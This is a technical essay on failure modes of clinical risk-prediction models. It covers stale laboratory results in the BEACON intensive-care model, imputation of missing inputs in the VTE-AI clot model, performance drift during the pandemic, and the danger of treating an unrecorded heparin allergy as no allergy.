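| Tuesday, 4 am | 73 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16 hours |
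| Tuesday, 8 am | 68 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 20 hours |

At 8 am on Tuesday, a model like BEACON has the correct blood pressure, and the fall from 80 to 68 should raise his risk score. But two other inputs lower it. The latest lactate on record is still 1.2, and its age of 20 hours suggests that nobody is worried about him. A new blood sample would correct both inputs, because the lactate would rise to 3.1 and its age would drop to zero, but the low score gives the staff no reason to take one.

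At 10 am his pressure reaches 64. A nurse now takes blood, and the lactate is 3.4. He is already in circulatory failure, and the model gave no warning.

### Why offline testing missed the problem

The developers had expected the age of results to matter. According to Noori and colleagues, the developers altered their test data to imitate evenly spaced measurements and found only a small effect. But they had left out of both training and testing the time points at which they couldn't tell whether a patient was in circulatory failure because lactate or blood pressure was missing.

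The labelling rules in the preprint by Hyland and colleagues show how an age limit would affect the man in the example, whose two lactate results, one normal and one high, are 22 hours apart. When lactate crossed 2 mmol/L during a gap of more than six hours, the team extended the first result forward by three hours and the second backward by three, and treated the time between as unknown. The man's lactate would therefore be unknown for the 16 hours from 3 pm on Monday to 7 am on Tuesday, which would remove most of the scores that relied on an old lactate.

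But if a patient had two normal results 22 hours apart, the team would fill the gap with a straight line between them, so the lactate would count as known throughout. The test therefore kept many old results from patients who had stayed well and dropped many from patients who had become ill. With that selection, a low score for an old lactate would nearly always look correct.

Live use has no such exclusions, because the software must score every time point. A team that tests a model on past records should count the hours it excluded and check what the model would have predicted for them. Even if the team can't tell whether a patient was ill at a given moment, it can still check whether the scores fall as the laboratory results get older.

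### Alarms in the first hour

The Bern doctors had also noticed that BEACON often raised an alarm just after a patient arrived. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. That hour was only about 1% of the time BEACON covered, since it made 223,840 predictions at five-minute intervals, or about 88 hours per admission.

The alarm rate in the first hour was about the same in patients who later developed organ failure (16.4%) as in those who stayed stable (17.4%), so these alarms gave doctors little information. Noori and colleagues point out that new patients are often unstable, their records still contain little data, and a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. Frequent testing at admission may also raise the scores if the model links recent tests to higher risk, but the study did not examine this.

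The hospital decided to stop sending doctors any alert that BEACON generates in a patient's first hour. The rule is simple and based on local data, but it may withhold useful alerts. In the original offline tests, the model caught over 95% of episodes of circulatory failure in the first eight hours of a stay and only about 83% after the first day. The rule affects only one of those eight hours, and the study doesn't report whether it delayed anyone's treatment.

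### Repeat tests after an alarm

BEACON may also affect the age of its own data. In the four hours after an alarm, the probability of a new lactate test was 74%, compared with 60% after randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients. Adjusted for the time since the last test, the testing rate after an alarm was 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval, 1.29 to 2.62).

Doctors may order a test to check the alarm, or they may have independently noticed the same fall in blood pressure that set off the model's alarm and would have ordered the test anyway. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

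If alarms lead to tests, they reinforce the model's dependence on test timing. A patient with an alarm gets a new lactate result, which keeps the score responsive, while a patient without one may go untested, and their score then falls further as the last result ages.

The records come from a randomized trial in which parts of the unit alternate between periods with and without BEACON alerts, but the log covers only patients in the periods with alerts. If the hospital also stores the scores from the other periods, it can count how often staff order a lactate when the model would have raised an alarm but staff were not shown one. The trial will measure deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial registration, *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON*, lists a planned enrolment of 1,962 patients and a primary completion date of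 May 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the alerts help patients.

### A maximum age for each test

The most direct remedy is to stop carrying a result forward after a set time. Hyland and colleagues set that time separately for each measurement, from how often staff usually repeat it:

maximum age = median interval + interquartile range

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the intervals. If staff typically repeat lactate after 4 hours and the interquartile range is 3 hours, the software carries a result forward for 7 hours. The value then moves in a straight line to the patient's recent median. With these figures, the move takes 20 hours, after which the value stays at the median until a new result arrives.

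This stops one extreme result from counting for too long, but it doesn't help the man in the example. His earlier results were all normal, so his median is normal, and at 20 hours the model still uses a lactate of about 1.2. The formula also bases the limit on staff habits. Clinicians should instead base it on how quickly the value could become dangerous in the patients the model covers. The limit may be a few hours for lactate in intensive care and can probably be longer for sodium in a stable ward patient.

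A maximum age works only if the software also has a sensible rule for filling the inputs that expired results leave empty. If it substitutes a normal value, as VC-MAES does for tests that a patient has never had, the man's score hardly changes.

An age limit also requires correct time stamps. Hyland and colleagues found that 8% of admissions in the Bern records had time stamp errors, because staff could enter the sampling time by hand and sometimes got the month or year wrong. The software should at least reject results dated in the future, which would otherwise never expire.

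### Age as an input

BEACON takes the age of each result as an input and learns during training how to use it. There is good evidence that this kind of information improves average accuracy. In the Boston study, timing and value together predicted survival better than either alone for 127 of 210 tests. Sim and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of CONCERN, a system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping as a sign that they are worried about a patient. Using CONCERN was associated with fewer deaths and shorter stays.

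The Bern results show that this approach makes the model least sensitive when nobody is worried, which is when an independent warning would be most useful. Its predictions will also become less reliable if testing habits change. If a hospital started to measure lactate in every patient each morning, a fresh result would no longer mean that a doctor was concerned, but the model would still raise the patient's predicted risk.

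A hospital that already uses such a model should group its past predictions by the age of the main test and calculate the observed-to-expected ratio in each group. If the ratio is near 1 for fresh results and 3 for results over 12 hours old, the scores for patients with old results are far too low. The developers could then remove the timing inputs and retrain. Hyland and colleagues report that leaving out a whole category of inputs did little harm in offline tests because their inputs overlapped so much, but those tests excluded many of the hours that matter here. Removing the timing inputs also may not remove the effect, because a value carried forward for 20 hours stays constant, and the model may detect this from its summaries of recent values.

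### A time stamp beside the score

The software can show the age of the main results next to the score, for example "risk 2%; lactate 1.2, 20 hours ago". This is inexpensive, needs no retraining and lets the doctor see that the low score relies on an old result. There seems to be no published trial of whether it changes what doctors do, so the case for it rests on the risk in Bern that doctors will misread a falling score.

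A time stamp helps only if someone looks at the score. VTE-AI's trial software interrupts the doctor only when the risk is above 3.6%. If an old result keeps the score below that level, the doctor gets no alert and doesn't see the time stamp. Such a system should also show the time stamp elsewhere, such as on the ward's list of patients.

### A prompt to repeat the test

The software could also prompt staff to repeat an old test. The increase in lactate tests after BEACON alarms suggests that staff may respond to such prompts, though an alarm about organ failure is more urgent than a reminder about an old test. Hyland and colleagues expect more frequent lactate tests to improve predictions and allow earlier warnings, because lactate was the only one of their 20 leading variables whose removal clearly reduced accuracy.

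Sim and colleagues argue that doctors can go on choosing tests as they do now, without ordering extra ones, because the ward model VC-MAES had an AUROC of 0.86 even though 99% of admissions had no lactate result. This shows that a ward model can rank most patients well with few tests. But an average over 24,359 admissions reveals little about how the model performs for the few patients whose doctors wrongly saw no need for a test.

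Prompts to retest every patient would lead to many needless blood samples, so the software should select which patients to retest. For the man in intensive care, it would prompt for a new lactate test if the last result is old and more recent measurements have changed, such as a drop in blood pressure of more than 10 mmHg since that test. This would be better than selecting patients by the model's risk score, which may be low because of an old result.

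With a simple formula like VTE-AI's, the software can calculate whether a new result could trigger the prompt to prevent clots. If C-reactive protein has risen by 200 mg/L since the last test, the predicted odds of a clot go up by a factor of 1.8 (1.03 for each 10 mg/L, compounded 20 times). That rise would bring a patient to the 3.6% threshold for the prompt only if the current score is at least 2.0%. Below 2.0%, there is no reason to repeat the test just to update the score.

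### Withholding the score

The last option is to show no score when an important result is too old. Deployed systems already withhold output for related reasons. VC-MAES produces no score until the patient has at least one measurement of each of five vital signs, and the Bern system suppresses alerts in the first hour. These rules don't cover results that have become old, and neither study measured how withholding output affects patients.

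For the man in the example, "no score: lactate is 20 hours old" is safer than a risk of 1%, because it doesn't suggest that he is well. But if the software only sends alarms, a missing score looks the same as a low one, so staff must be able to see that the model has stopped scoring a patient, and someone must be responsible for getting the test done. Withholding the score also discards the warning in his falling blood pressure, so it makes sense only for tests that the model performs badly without.

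For an intensive-care model like BEACON, the hospital should probably start with a visible time stamp and a prompt to repeat lactate when the result is old and the vital signs have worsened. Neither requires retraining, and both address the failure that the Bern team found. The hospital should withhold scores only if its own records show that they are badly wrong when laboratory values are older than a certain age. VTE-AI runs once a day and depends mostly on diagnoses and whether the patient has a central line, so it would probably be enough to set a maximum age for each blood test and prompt staff to repeat tests for patients just below the threshold.

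## Decide what the model does with an empty field

A field can be empty because nobody ordered the laboratory test or because the result has passed its maximum age. A logistic regression needs a number for every input, so its developers have to choose in advance what the software enters when a field is empty. Imputation means filling the field with an estimate. The estimate can move a patient across the alert threshold, and its quality depends largely on why the field is empty.

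### Why a field is empty

A query for a patient's C-reactive protein (CRP) on the second day of a stay may find nothing for several reasons. The doctor may never have ordered the test. The patient may have had it at another hospital before a transfer, with a result of, say, 200 recorded only in the free text of the admission note. The local laboratory may have filed a result that the query missed because an interface stalled or because it didn't list the item code. A heart rate may also be missing because a nurse took the pulse but didn't chart it.

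These blanks look the same in the data, but they mean different things. Doctors tend to order CRP when they suspect infection or inflammation, so the lack of an order suggests that the patient seemed fairly well. This is called informative missingness, because whether staff did a test is itself evidence about the patient's risk. A stalled interface loses high and low results alike, so the blank it leaves doesn't suggest that the patient was well.

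The query can separate some of these cases if it also collects orders. If there is no order, nobody asked for the test. An order with no result several hours later suggests a lost sample, a delay or a broken feed, and someone should look for the result before the software estimates it.

### Blanks in VTE-AI's training data

VTE-AI's developers had to fill a large share of their data. Tillman and colleagues replaced each missing measurement with the median of the original admissions:

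| Input | Missing, 2018–2020 | Missing, January 2021 to June 2022 | Median, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 85.7% | 84.7% | 39 |
| Heart rate | 48.5% | 47.4% | 85 |
| Urea nitrogen | 16.9% | 21.4% | 16 |
| Chloride | 16.9% | 21.4% | 105 |
| Sodium | 16.2% | 21.0% | 138 |

The CRP figure is plausible because doctors don't test most inpatients for inflammation. But nurses take nearly every inpatient's pulse within hours of arrival, so most of the 64,155 missing heart rates were probably recorded in the hospital and never reached the research data.

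Patients with known values were older, had more illnesses and were more likely to develop a clot. This was true for heart rate as well as blood tests, so the gaps in heart rate were not random, even though they probably arose in the data route. For example, sicker patients may have spent more time on monitors that file their readings automatically.

Filling an empty field with the median hides whether the test was done. VTE-AI gives the same score to a patient whose doctor saw no reason to test CRP and a patient whose result was 39, the median, if their other inputs match. The tested patient is probably at higher risk. Six in seven admissions had no result, so the model learned what a CRP of 39 means mostly from untested patients.

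### An invented patient with missing data

Consider an invented patient with a CRP of 200, a heart rate of 120 and a cardiac arrhythmia, whose risk is 5.0% when the record is complete. If the CRP result is missing, the software uses 39, which is 161 units lower. VTE-AI multiplies the odds by 1.03 for every 10 units, so the calculation is:

odds with the true CRP = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

factor lost = 1.03^16.1 = 1.61

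odds with the median = 0.0526 / 1.61 = 0.0327, or a risk of 3.2%

The trial's threshold is 3.6%, so the doctor would get no prompt. The other inputs work the same way, with published odds ratios of 1.07 for every 10 heartbeats a minute and 2.84 for an arrhythmia:

| What is missing | What the software uses | Score | Above 3.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The true values | 5.0% | Yes |
| Heart rate | 85 instead of 120 | 4.0% | Yes |
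| CRP | 39 instead of 200 | 3.2% | No |
| Arrhythmia code | No instead of yes | 1.8% | No |
| CRP and arrhythmia code | Both of the above | 1.1% | No |

The CRP result is close enough to the threshold that uncertainty in the odds ratio could change whether the prompt appears. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is 1.02 to 1.04. At 1.02, the patient would score 3.7% without the test and still trigger the prompt. At 1.04, the score would be 2.7%, too low to trigger it. The arrhythmia result is less sensitive to this kind of uncertainty, with the score staying between 1.5% and 2.1% across the confidence interval for its odds ratio.

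This calculation applies the published formula, and the trial's software may work differently. Walsh and colleagues list CRP, heart rate and diagnostic codes among the data the software collects, but they don't state in their protocol what happens when one is missing.

Replacing a missing CRP with the median of 39 can lower the predicted odds more than it can raise them. CRP can't fall below zero, so the median raises the odds by at most 12%, but it cuts them by more than half for a patient whose true value is 300. The few large errors affect patients with severe inflammation. By contrast, higher urea nitrogen slightly lowers the predicted risk (an odds ratio of 0.91 per 10 units). If a patient with a true value of 60 has no recorded result, using the median of 16 raises the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

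Whether 3.2% is a bad estimate depends on why the CRP result is missing. If nobody ordered the test, 3.2% is roughly what Vanderbilt's data predict for a patient whose other inputs are the same, because the model learned mainly from patients without a CRP. It may be too low for this patient but should be about right on average for the group. If the laboratory measured a CRP of 200 and the interface lost the result, the patient belongs to a different, sicker group, so 3.2% is wrong.

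### Alternatives to the median

Regression imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other data. The developers fit an equation to patients who had the test, such as

estimated CRP = a₀ + a₁(heart rate) + a₂(pneumonia) + …

and store it with the model. If it gave 110 for the invented patient, the score would be 3.9% and the prompt would appear. The method runs easily on one live patient, provided that the inputs to the equation are present. Its weakness is that it learns only from tested patients. For an untested patient who looks the same on paper, the estimate will probably be too high.

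A single estimate also hides how uncertain it is. Multiple imputation instead draws several plausible values at random. During training, the developers make perhaps 20 completed copies of the data, fit the model to each and average the weights. For a live patient, the software can draw several values from a stored distribution, calculate the risk with each and average the results. If the draws were 10, 40, 80 and 200, the invented patient's risks would be 2.9%, 3.2%, 3.6% and 5.0%, averaging 3.7%. From the spread, the doctor can see that the missing test could decide whether the prompt appears.

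Standard programs for multiple imputation work on a whole dataset, so a hospital can't simply run one on a single patient. It needs the imputation equations from training, saved in a form that its EHR can run. It should also keep the random draws the same each time, or a patient near the threshold could trigger a prompt at one calculation and not at the next, even though the record hasn't changed.

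A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 if the value is absent and 0 if it is present:

log-odds = … + b₁(CRP, or 39 if missing) + b₂(1 if CRP is missing)

The second weight lets the model give untested patients a different risk from patients with a measured 39. This method is easy to run live and usually improves ranking when missingness is informative. VTE-AI does something similar with the type of admission, where "unknown" is its own category, with an odds ratio of 1.56 compared with elective admissions. That estimate comes from 530 admissions and 7 clots, and its confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 3.50. In the later data, only 67 admissions fell into the category and none had a clot. The weight on an indicator for a rarely empty field is therefore close to a guess. An indicator for CRP would have plenty of data, but it would make the score depend on doctors' testing habits.

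Developers can also leave empty fields unfilled by fitting a separate model for each pattern of available data and using the one that matches the patient. Vanderbilt could fit one model with CRP on the 18,963 original admissions that had a result and another without it on the rest. But five measurements that can each be present or absent give 32 patterns, and 1,187 clots are too few to fit a model for each. Sodium, chloride and urea nitrogen usually come from the same blood panel, so treating them as one measurement would reduce the number of patterns to eight, though some would still be rare.

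The last choice is to give no score when an input is missing. This is sensible for an input that is essential to the model and nearly always available. If VTE-AI gave no score whenever CRP was missing, it would score only about one admission in seven.

### Use the same rule in training and on the ward

Developers fit a model's weights to its training data, including the values they filled in for empty fields. If the live software fills empty fields differently, those weights no longer fit the inputs.

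The crudest mismatch occurs when a program turns a blank into zero. A sodium of 0 is impossible in a living patient, but the formula accepts it. VTE-AI multiplies the odds by 1.10 for every 5 units of sodium, so entering 0 instead of 138 divides the odds by about 14 and lowers a predicted risk of 5.0% to 0.4%.

A programmer might make a subtler change that can look like an improvement, such as refreshing the medians each year. The median CRP at Vanderbilt rose from 39.0 to 50.6 in the later admissions, so refreshing it would raise the odds by about 3.5% for every patient without a test. The increase is small, but it applies to more than four-fifths of patients and would push some of those just below the threshold over it. The medians are part of the model, like its weights, so the hospital should store them together and change them only when it refits or recalibrates the model.

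Heart rate has the opposite problem. In training, almost half of the patients had a filled value of 85, but a live query may find a real heart rate for nearly everyone. Real values are better, but the model learned its weight for heart rate from data in which the known values belonged mostly to sicker patients. More complete data may therefore change the calibration, though probably only modestly, since the weight is small.

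When developers use multiple imputation to fill gaps in the training data, the usual statistical advice is to include the outcome in the imputation equation, because this gives better estimates of the model's weights. On the ward, nobody yet knows whether the patient will develop a clot, so the live equation has to work without the outcome. The developers should test the model with the live equation, or its reported accuracy may be too high.

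### When testing habits change

Even an identical rule can start to fail if the reasons for missing data change. This seems to have happened at the University of Pennsylvania during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its cancer clinics use a model, Conversation Connect, to estimate the probability that an outpatient will die within 180 days. If the estimate is 10% or higher, the software prompts the clinician to consider discussing the patient's wishes for care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of 237,336 appointments, compared the model's scores before March 2020 with those from June to December of that year.

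The model uses laboratory values from the previous 180 days. Before the pandemic, 17.7% of appointments had no laboratory tests in that window, compared with 24.1% in the later period. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% without tests and 14.0% with them. In normal times such a gap may be reasonable, because a patient who needs no blood tests for six months is often doing well. During the pandemic, some patients probably missed tests because they stayed at home, and their empty fields looked the same as those of patients who needed no tests.

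The share of deaths within 180 days that the model had flagged in advance fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. Its average score fell from 13.2% to 11.0%, although overall mortality was similar.

Missing tests explain only part of this drop. If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and average scores with and without tests had matched those in the later period, the overall average would have been about 11.8%. By this rough calculation, the extra missing tests account for 0.8 of the 2.2 points, or a little over a third. The rest must have come from lower scores within the two groups. Telemedicine rose from almost none to 26.4% of appointments, but its scores were less than one point lower than those for in-person visits.

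The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more cautious. It concludes that fewer laboratory tests "may have contributed" and that calibration and overall ranking did not markedly decline. Stable ranking is compatible with the missed deaths, because a general fall in scores doesn't change the order of patients. Stable calibration is harder to reconcile with lower scores and unchanged mortality. The loss at the threshold matters most to a hospital, because the threshold determines whether the prompt appears.

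VTE-AI's own data show a milder change, with the share of admissions without a sodium result rising from 16.2% to 21.0% between the two periods. Sodium has little weight in the model, so the effect on scores should be small. But the rise happened within one hospital using one record system, so missing-data rates are worth charting after a model goes live.

### Missing tests in patients with sepsis

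Empty fields are a harder problem for sepsis models, because doctors may not order the tests that reveal organ failure until they suspect sepsis. In *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, Lam, Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 5,985 patients with sepsis at two University of California San Diego hospitals. They compared the time of the first blood culture or antibiotic, which they took as the moment doctors suspected sepsis, with the time the record first met the official American criteria for organ failure.

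They then counted how many of five laboratory components of those criteria, such as lactate and creatinine, were missing in the six hours before doctors suspected sepsis:

| Unit | Organ failure recorded after suspicion | Tests missing if recorded after | Tests missing if recorded before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 48.7% of patients | 4.23 of 5 | 2.83 of 5 |
| General wards | 30.8% | 4.04 of 5 | 3.38 of 5 |
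| Intensive care | 14.4% | 3.98 of 5 | 3.19 of 5 |

When the record of organ failure came late, the median delay was 1.7 hours in the emergency department and 6.8 hours on the wards.

The result is partly circular. A record can't show high creatinine until someone measures it, so patients with missing tests will tend to meet the criteria later regardless of their true condition. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the organs had failed before the test. They also didn't test a prediction model. Five of the six authors have ties to Healcisio, a company that sells decision-support software, and the team plans to build a system that can order laboratory tests itself.

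The counts are still useful to anyone who runs a sepsis model. In the hours when an early warning would help most, the typical patient on a ward has no recent result for three or four of the five tests. If the software fills every gap with a normal value, the patient's organs appear to be working. A sepsis model therefore needs testing on these hours, with the gaps left in.

### Automated Padua scores

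An absent diagnosis code counts as a no, so the best way to find out how many diagnoses the codes miss is to have a person read the chart. Researchers have done this for the Padua score, which adds up points for 11 risk factors. The maximum is 20, and a patient with 4 or more counts as high risk. *Implementation of a clinical decision support tool to improve the adequate prescription* reports that clinical guidelines still recommend the score for patients who are not having surgery.

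Pavon, Sloane and colleagues (2018), in *Automated versus Manual Data Extraction of the Padua Prediction Score*, compared scores calculated by a program with scores calculated by a trained reader for 311 patients aged 70 or over on the general medical wards of an academic hospital. The program used coded fields from earlier visits and the first 24 hours of the stay. The reader also used the doctors' notes. The reader classed 129 patients as high risk, and the program classed 75 as high risk. The program agreed with the reader on only 46% of the patients the reader classed as high risk, but on 94% of those the reader classed as low risk.

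The program's errors varied with the type of data. It found 94% to 98% of the cases of obesity and restricted mobility, which it took mostly from measurements and orders. It found 52% to 74% of the cases of chronic conditions such as heart failure, and only 6% to 34% of the cases of active cancer, infection and heart attack. The program found active cancer in 7 patients, while the reader found it in 33.

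Active cancer carries 3 points in this score, so missing it can move a patient out of the high-risk group. A 75-year-old with active cancer has 4 points, 3 for the cancer and 1 for age, and is in the high-risk group. Without the cancer code, the same patient has 1 point. The team looked for cancer only in the admitting diagnoses, to avoid counting old cancers that remained on the problem list. They note that a wider search would have found more true cases but might also have added some false ones.

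An earlier study, *Automating venous thromboembolism risk calculation using electronic health record data* (2017), reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that an automated Padua score predicted clots about as well as a manual one, even though the two often disagreed about individual risk factors. The automated score had an AUROC of 0.81 among patients who received no preventive drugs. The study had automated scores for 30,726 patients but manual scores for only 300. At Vanderbilt's clot rates, three or four of those 300 would have had clots, too few to show that one score predicts better than the other.

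The two studies also measure different things, since a score that ranks patients well can still put patients on the wrong side of a cut-off. The cut-off of 4 came from scores based on full clinical information, so a hospital that calculates the score from codes alone should expect totals to be too low. In Pavon and colleagues' sample, the average was 2.8 instead of 3.6.

Tillman and colleagues cite this underestimation as a reason to build a new model. VTE-AI has an advantage here because its weights come from coded data. If coders miss a third of arrhythmias in both training and use, the weights and intercept already account for that on average. The advantage disappears if the codes available when the model runs are less complete than the training codes, as they probably are on the second day of a stay.

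Pavon and colleagues suggest accepting an automated total of 4 or more, since the program seldom overestimated, and treating a lower total as indeterminate until a clinician has checked the items that the codes capture badly. Three-quarters of their patients scored below 4, so these checks would take back some of the time that automation saves, but clinicians would need to check only a few items, such as cancer, infection and earlier clots.

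### Recovering diagnoses from notes

A language model could answer those questions by reading the notes. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* tested six open-source models on anonymized records from 30 hospitals. With help from 19 specialists, the researchers developed the models' instructions using 50 cases from 10 hospitals, then tested the models on 200 cases from the other 20. The models filled in the Padua score and the Caprini score, a longer clot score used mostly for surgical patients.

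Agreement on single items was 0.97 for both scores, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no item, this measure is twice the share of matching answers minus one, so 0.97 means about 98.5% of answers matched. Agreement on the final risk group was also high for Padua (0.92) but much lower for Caprini (0.73), possibly because Caprini has up to 36 items and Padua has 11. If each item had a 98.5% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 11 Padua items would be right in 85% of patients, but all 36 Caprini items in only 58%.

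The method takes about 6 seconds per patient for Padua and 13 for Caprini, which is fast enough for a daily score. But the test was retrospective and measured agreement on the items, so it doesn't show whether patients would have fewer clots. A hospital would also need to check that the model reads only notes written before the prediction and doesn't count a disease the doctor considered and ruled out.

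Notes can supply values and diagnoses that someone wrote down in free text, but not a CRP that nobody measured. The hospital also can't simply add the extracted data to an existing model. In Pavon and colleagues' sample, the reader found 139 acute infections and the codes showed 71. If a language model did as well as the reader and supplied VTE-AI's pneumonia input, many more patients might count as having pneumonia than in training, but VTE-AI's weight for pneumonia would still reflect coded cases. The scores would rise and might overestimate the risk. Vanderbilt would have to refit VTE-AI on diagnoses that the language model had extracted from old notes, or at least recalibrate it after a period with the scores hidden from clinicians.

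### Test the rule before choosing it

A team can compare these methods on its own records. To imitate a broken feed, it takes patients who had a CRP result, deletes the result, fills the gap with each candidate rule and counts how many patients cross the 3.6% threshold in either direction. The team learns little from this about untested patients, because tested patients are sicker. For untested patients, it has to compare predicted and observed clots directly. If the observed-to-expected ratio among them is close to 1, the rule works for that group, even if the CRP value it fills in is medically implausible.

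VTE-AI should probably keep its medians for now, because its weights depend on them. A missing indicator for CRP is worth testing at the next refit if doctors' ordering habits are stable. Until then, the software can show how much a missing result matters by calculating the score at a low and a high value. For the invented patient, it could display "risk 3.2%, CRP not available; 2.9% if CRP is 10, 5.0% if it is 200". Like the time stamp for an old result, this line belongs on the ward's patient list, so that a doctor can decide whether the patient needs the test.

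## Stop unrecorded allergies from being read as no allergy

An empty allergy field can also cause harm when the risk score is correct. Suppose a woman is on the second day of a stay in a hospital that runs VTE-AI. Every input is current and correct, and the model correctly estimates her risk of a clot at 5.0%. She has no order for heparin, so the software recommends it. Two months ago, at another hospital, heparin made her platelet count collapse and caused a clot in her arm. Her new hospital has no record of this reaction, and giving her heparin again could kill her.

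The fault is in the check between the score and the order, so recalibrating the model or improving its rule for missing inputs wouldn't help her.

### The alert's three conditions

Written as a formula, the trial's rule for showing a prompt is:

prompt = (risk above 3.6%) and (no active order for a preventive drug) and (no contraindication documented)

The software has to calculate the risk, but it treats the conditions about orders and contraindications as met when it finds no record of either. If nobody has recorded a patient's reaction to heparin, the formula gives the same result as if the patient had never had one.

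The search for contraindications also seems narrow. Walsh and colleagues describe it as a check of the admission order sets, the standard forms doctors use when admitting a patient. Their protocol lists a history of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), the reaction the woman had, as a permanent contraindication, but it doesn't state whether the software also looks for HIT in the allergy list, old diagnosis codes or notes.

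A doctor who knows that a patient once reacted to heparin won't order it. If the doctor doesn't also document the contraindication, the software finds no order and no reason for its absence, so it treats the doctor's deliberate decision as an oversight.

The doctor can still catch the error. The prompt lets the doctor order the drug, enter a contraindication, state that the patient already receives acceptable prophylaxis, or disagree. A dismissed prompt returns daily, so doctors may record an allergy they know about to stop it. But disagreeing also stops the prompts for that stay, and unless the doctor records the reason, the allergy will still be missing from the record at the next admission.

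The trial has no independent safety board. Walsh and colleagues justify this partly because the prompts go only to patients whom the admitting team has judged free of contraindications, but a blank form doesn't show that anyone made that judgement. The trial's safety outcome is bleeding, and it doesn't count heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) separately. If the recommended heparin caused a clot in a vein, the trial would therefore count it as a clot that the alert had failed to prevent.

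### Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia

Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) is an immune reaction in which heparin, a drug meant to prevent clots, causes them. In the American Society of Hematology's 2018 guideline, Cuker, Arepally and colleagues define it by antibodies that bind to heparin joined to platelet factor 4, a platelet protein. The antibodies activate platelets, which then form clots. The body also clears many platelets from the blood, so the platelet count falls even as the risk of a clot rises.

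In heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), the platelet count typically drops by half or more within 5 to 10 days of the first heparin dose. According to *Postoperative Thrombocytopenia in Cardiac Surgery*, HIT occurs in about one in 1,500 hospital admissions, around half of the patients develop clots, and mortality can reach 30%. Doctors have to stop all heparin, including the small amounts that nurses use to flush catheters, and give a different anticoagulant such as argatroban.

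The danger of a second exposure depends on how recent the first reaction was. *Hidden Heparins* (Fogarty, 2006) explains that the antibodies remain detectable for a median of 85 days, and that heparin given during that time can bring HIT back within a day. The woman in the example is still in this period.

After the antibodies have gone, the risk appears much lower. In *Heparin Reexposure in Patients With a History of Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia*, Dhakal, Giri and colleagues (2015) collected 141 published instances of re-exposure and found that HIT recurred in 2.1%. In *Serological investigation of patients with a previous history of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, Warkentin and Sheppard (2014) followed 20 patients who received heparin again an average of 4.4 years later, and one had a recurrence. Most patients in both studies had heart or blood vessel surgery, often with precautions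 such as a different anticoagulant afterwards, so these low rates may not apply to a ward patient who gets daily heparin injections for a week.

### Where a hospital records HIT

A past episode of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) may appear on the allergy list, as a diagnosis code, in free text or nowhere. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordinary drug-allergy check usually reads only the allergy list. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* points out that antibody results, nursing charts and notes do not feed into that list. The list can therefore stay empty even after a laboratory reports a positive HIT test.

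Fogarty describes a dialysis patient whose doctors diagnosed heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) and wrote in her chart that she should receive no more heparin. When she returned a month later, the dialysis unit gave her heparin repeatedly. Her hand lost its blood supply and she died, presumably of an overwhelming infection, but the autopsy found clots in the vessels of her skin that strongly suggested continuing HIT. The warning was in a note, and the unit kept its own heparin, so staff could give it without the pharmacy seeing an order.

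Sometimes there is no warning to find. *Identify patients at high risk for heparin reaction* describes three patients who already had antibodies for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) when they came to hospital and received heparin. Staff quickly stopped the heparin for two of them, and neither was harmed, but the third developed a new clot and died.

None of these cases involved a risk model, and the other studies discussed here don't document a patient harmed because a model's prompt led a doctor to order a drug to which the patient had an unrecorded allergy. The danger from VTE-AI's prompt is inferred from how the alert works and from harm that heparin has caused when no such alert was involved.

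### How much the allergy list misses

Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared two record systems in Madrid, one at La Paz University Hospital and one in primary care. The systems do not synchronise their allergy lists. All 223 patients in the study had a drug allergy recorded somewhere:

| Where the allergy appeared | Patients |
|---|---|
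| Hospital system only | 94 |
| Both systems | 88 |
| Primary care system only | 36 |
| Free text only | 5 |

Checking the hospital's list would miss 41 of the 223 patients (18%). For 12 of the 88 patients with an entry in both systems, the two systems listed entirely different drugs. One patient was given amoxicillin because the allergy was missing from the electronic record and no alert appeared. The patient went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

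Bakor and Ramírez also report a kappa of −0.25, meaning that the two systems agreed less often than they would by chance. This overstates the disagreement because the study left out patients with no allergy recorded in either system, on whom the two systems agree. Adding 1,000 such patients would raise the kappa to about 0.52. Leaving them out doesn't affect the 18% figure, which describes only patients with a known allergy.

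The study could not count allergies that nobody had written down. *Approaches to Recording Drug Allergies in Electronic Health Records*, based on interviews with British clinicians and other experts, concludes that most drug reactions probably go unrecognised or unreported. The true share of allergies missing from a hospital's list is therefore probably higher than 18%.

### Recorded, confirmed absent or never asked

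A yes-or-no field for contraindications cannot distinguish a patient who has no heparin allergy from one whom nobody has asked. The software needs three states:

| State | What the record should hold | What the prompt should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction recorded | The drug, the reaction, its date and any test result | Suggest preventing clots without heparin |
| Absence confirmed | Who asked, and when | Recommend heparin |
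| Never asked | Nothing | Ask before recommending heparin |

The common entry "no known drug allergies" gives more information than a blank field, but it does not confirm that the patient has no allergy. *High-throughput framework for genetic analyses of adverse drug reactions* notes that some patients with this entry have never taken the drug in question and may react when they do. Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) may also go unrecorded because a patient who thinks of an allergy as a rash may not mention a low platelet count. It is better to ask whether the patient has ever been told to avoid heparin, or has had low platelets or a clot after receiving it.

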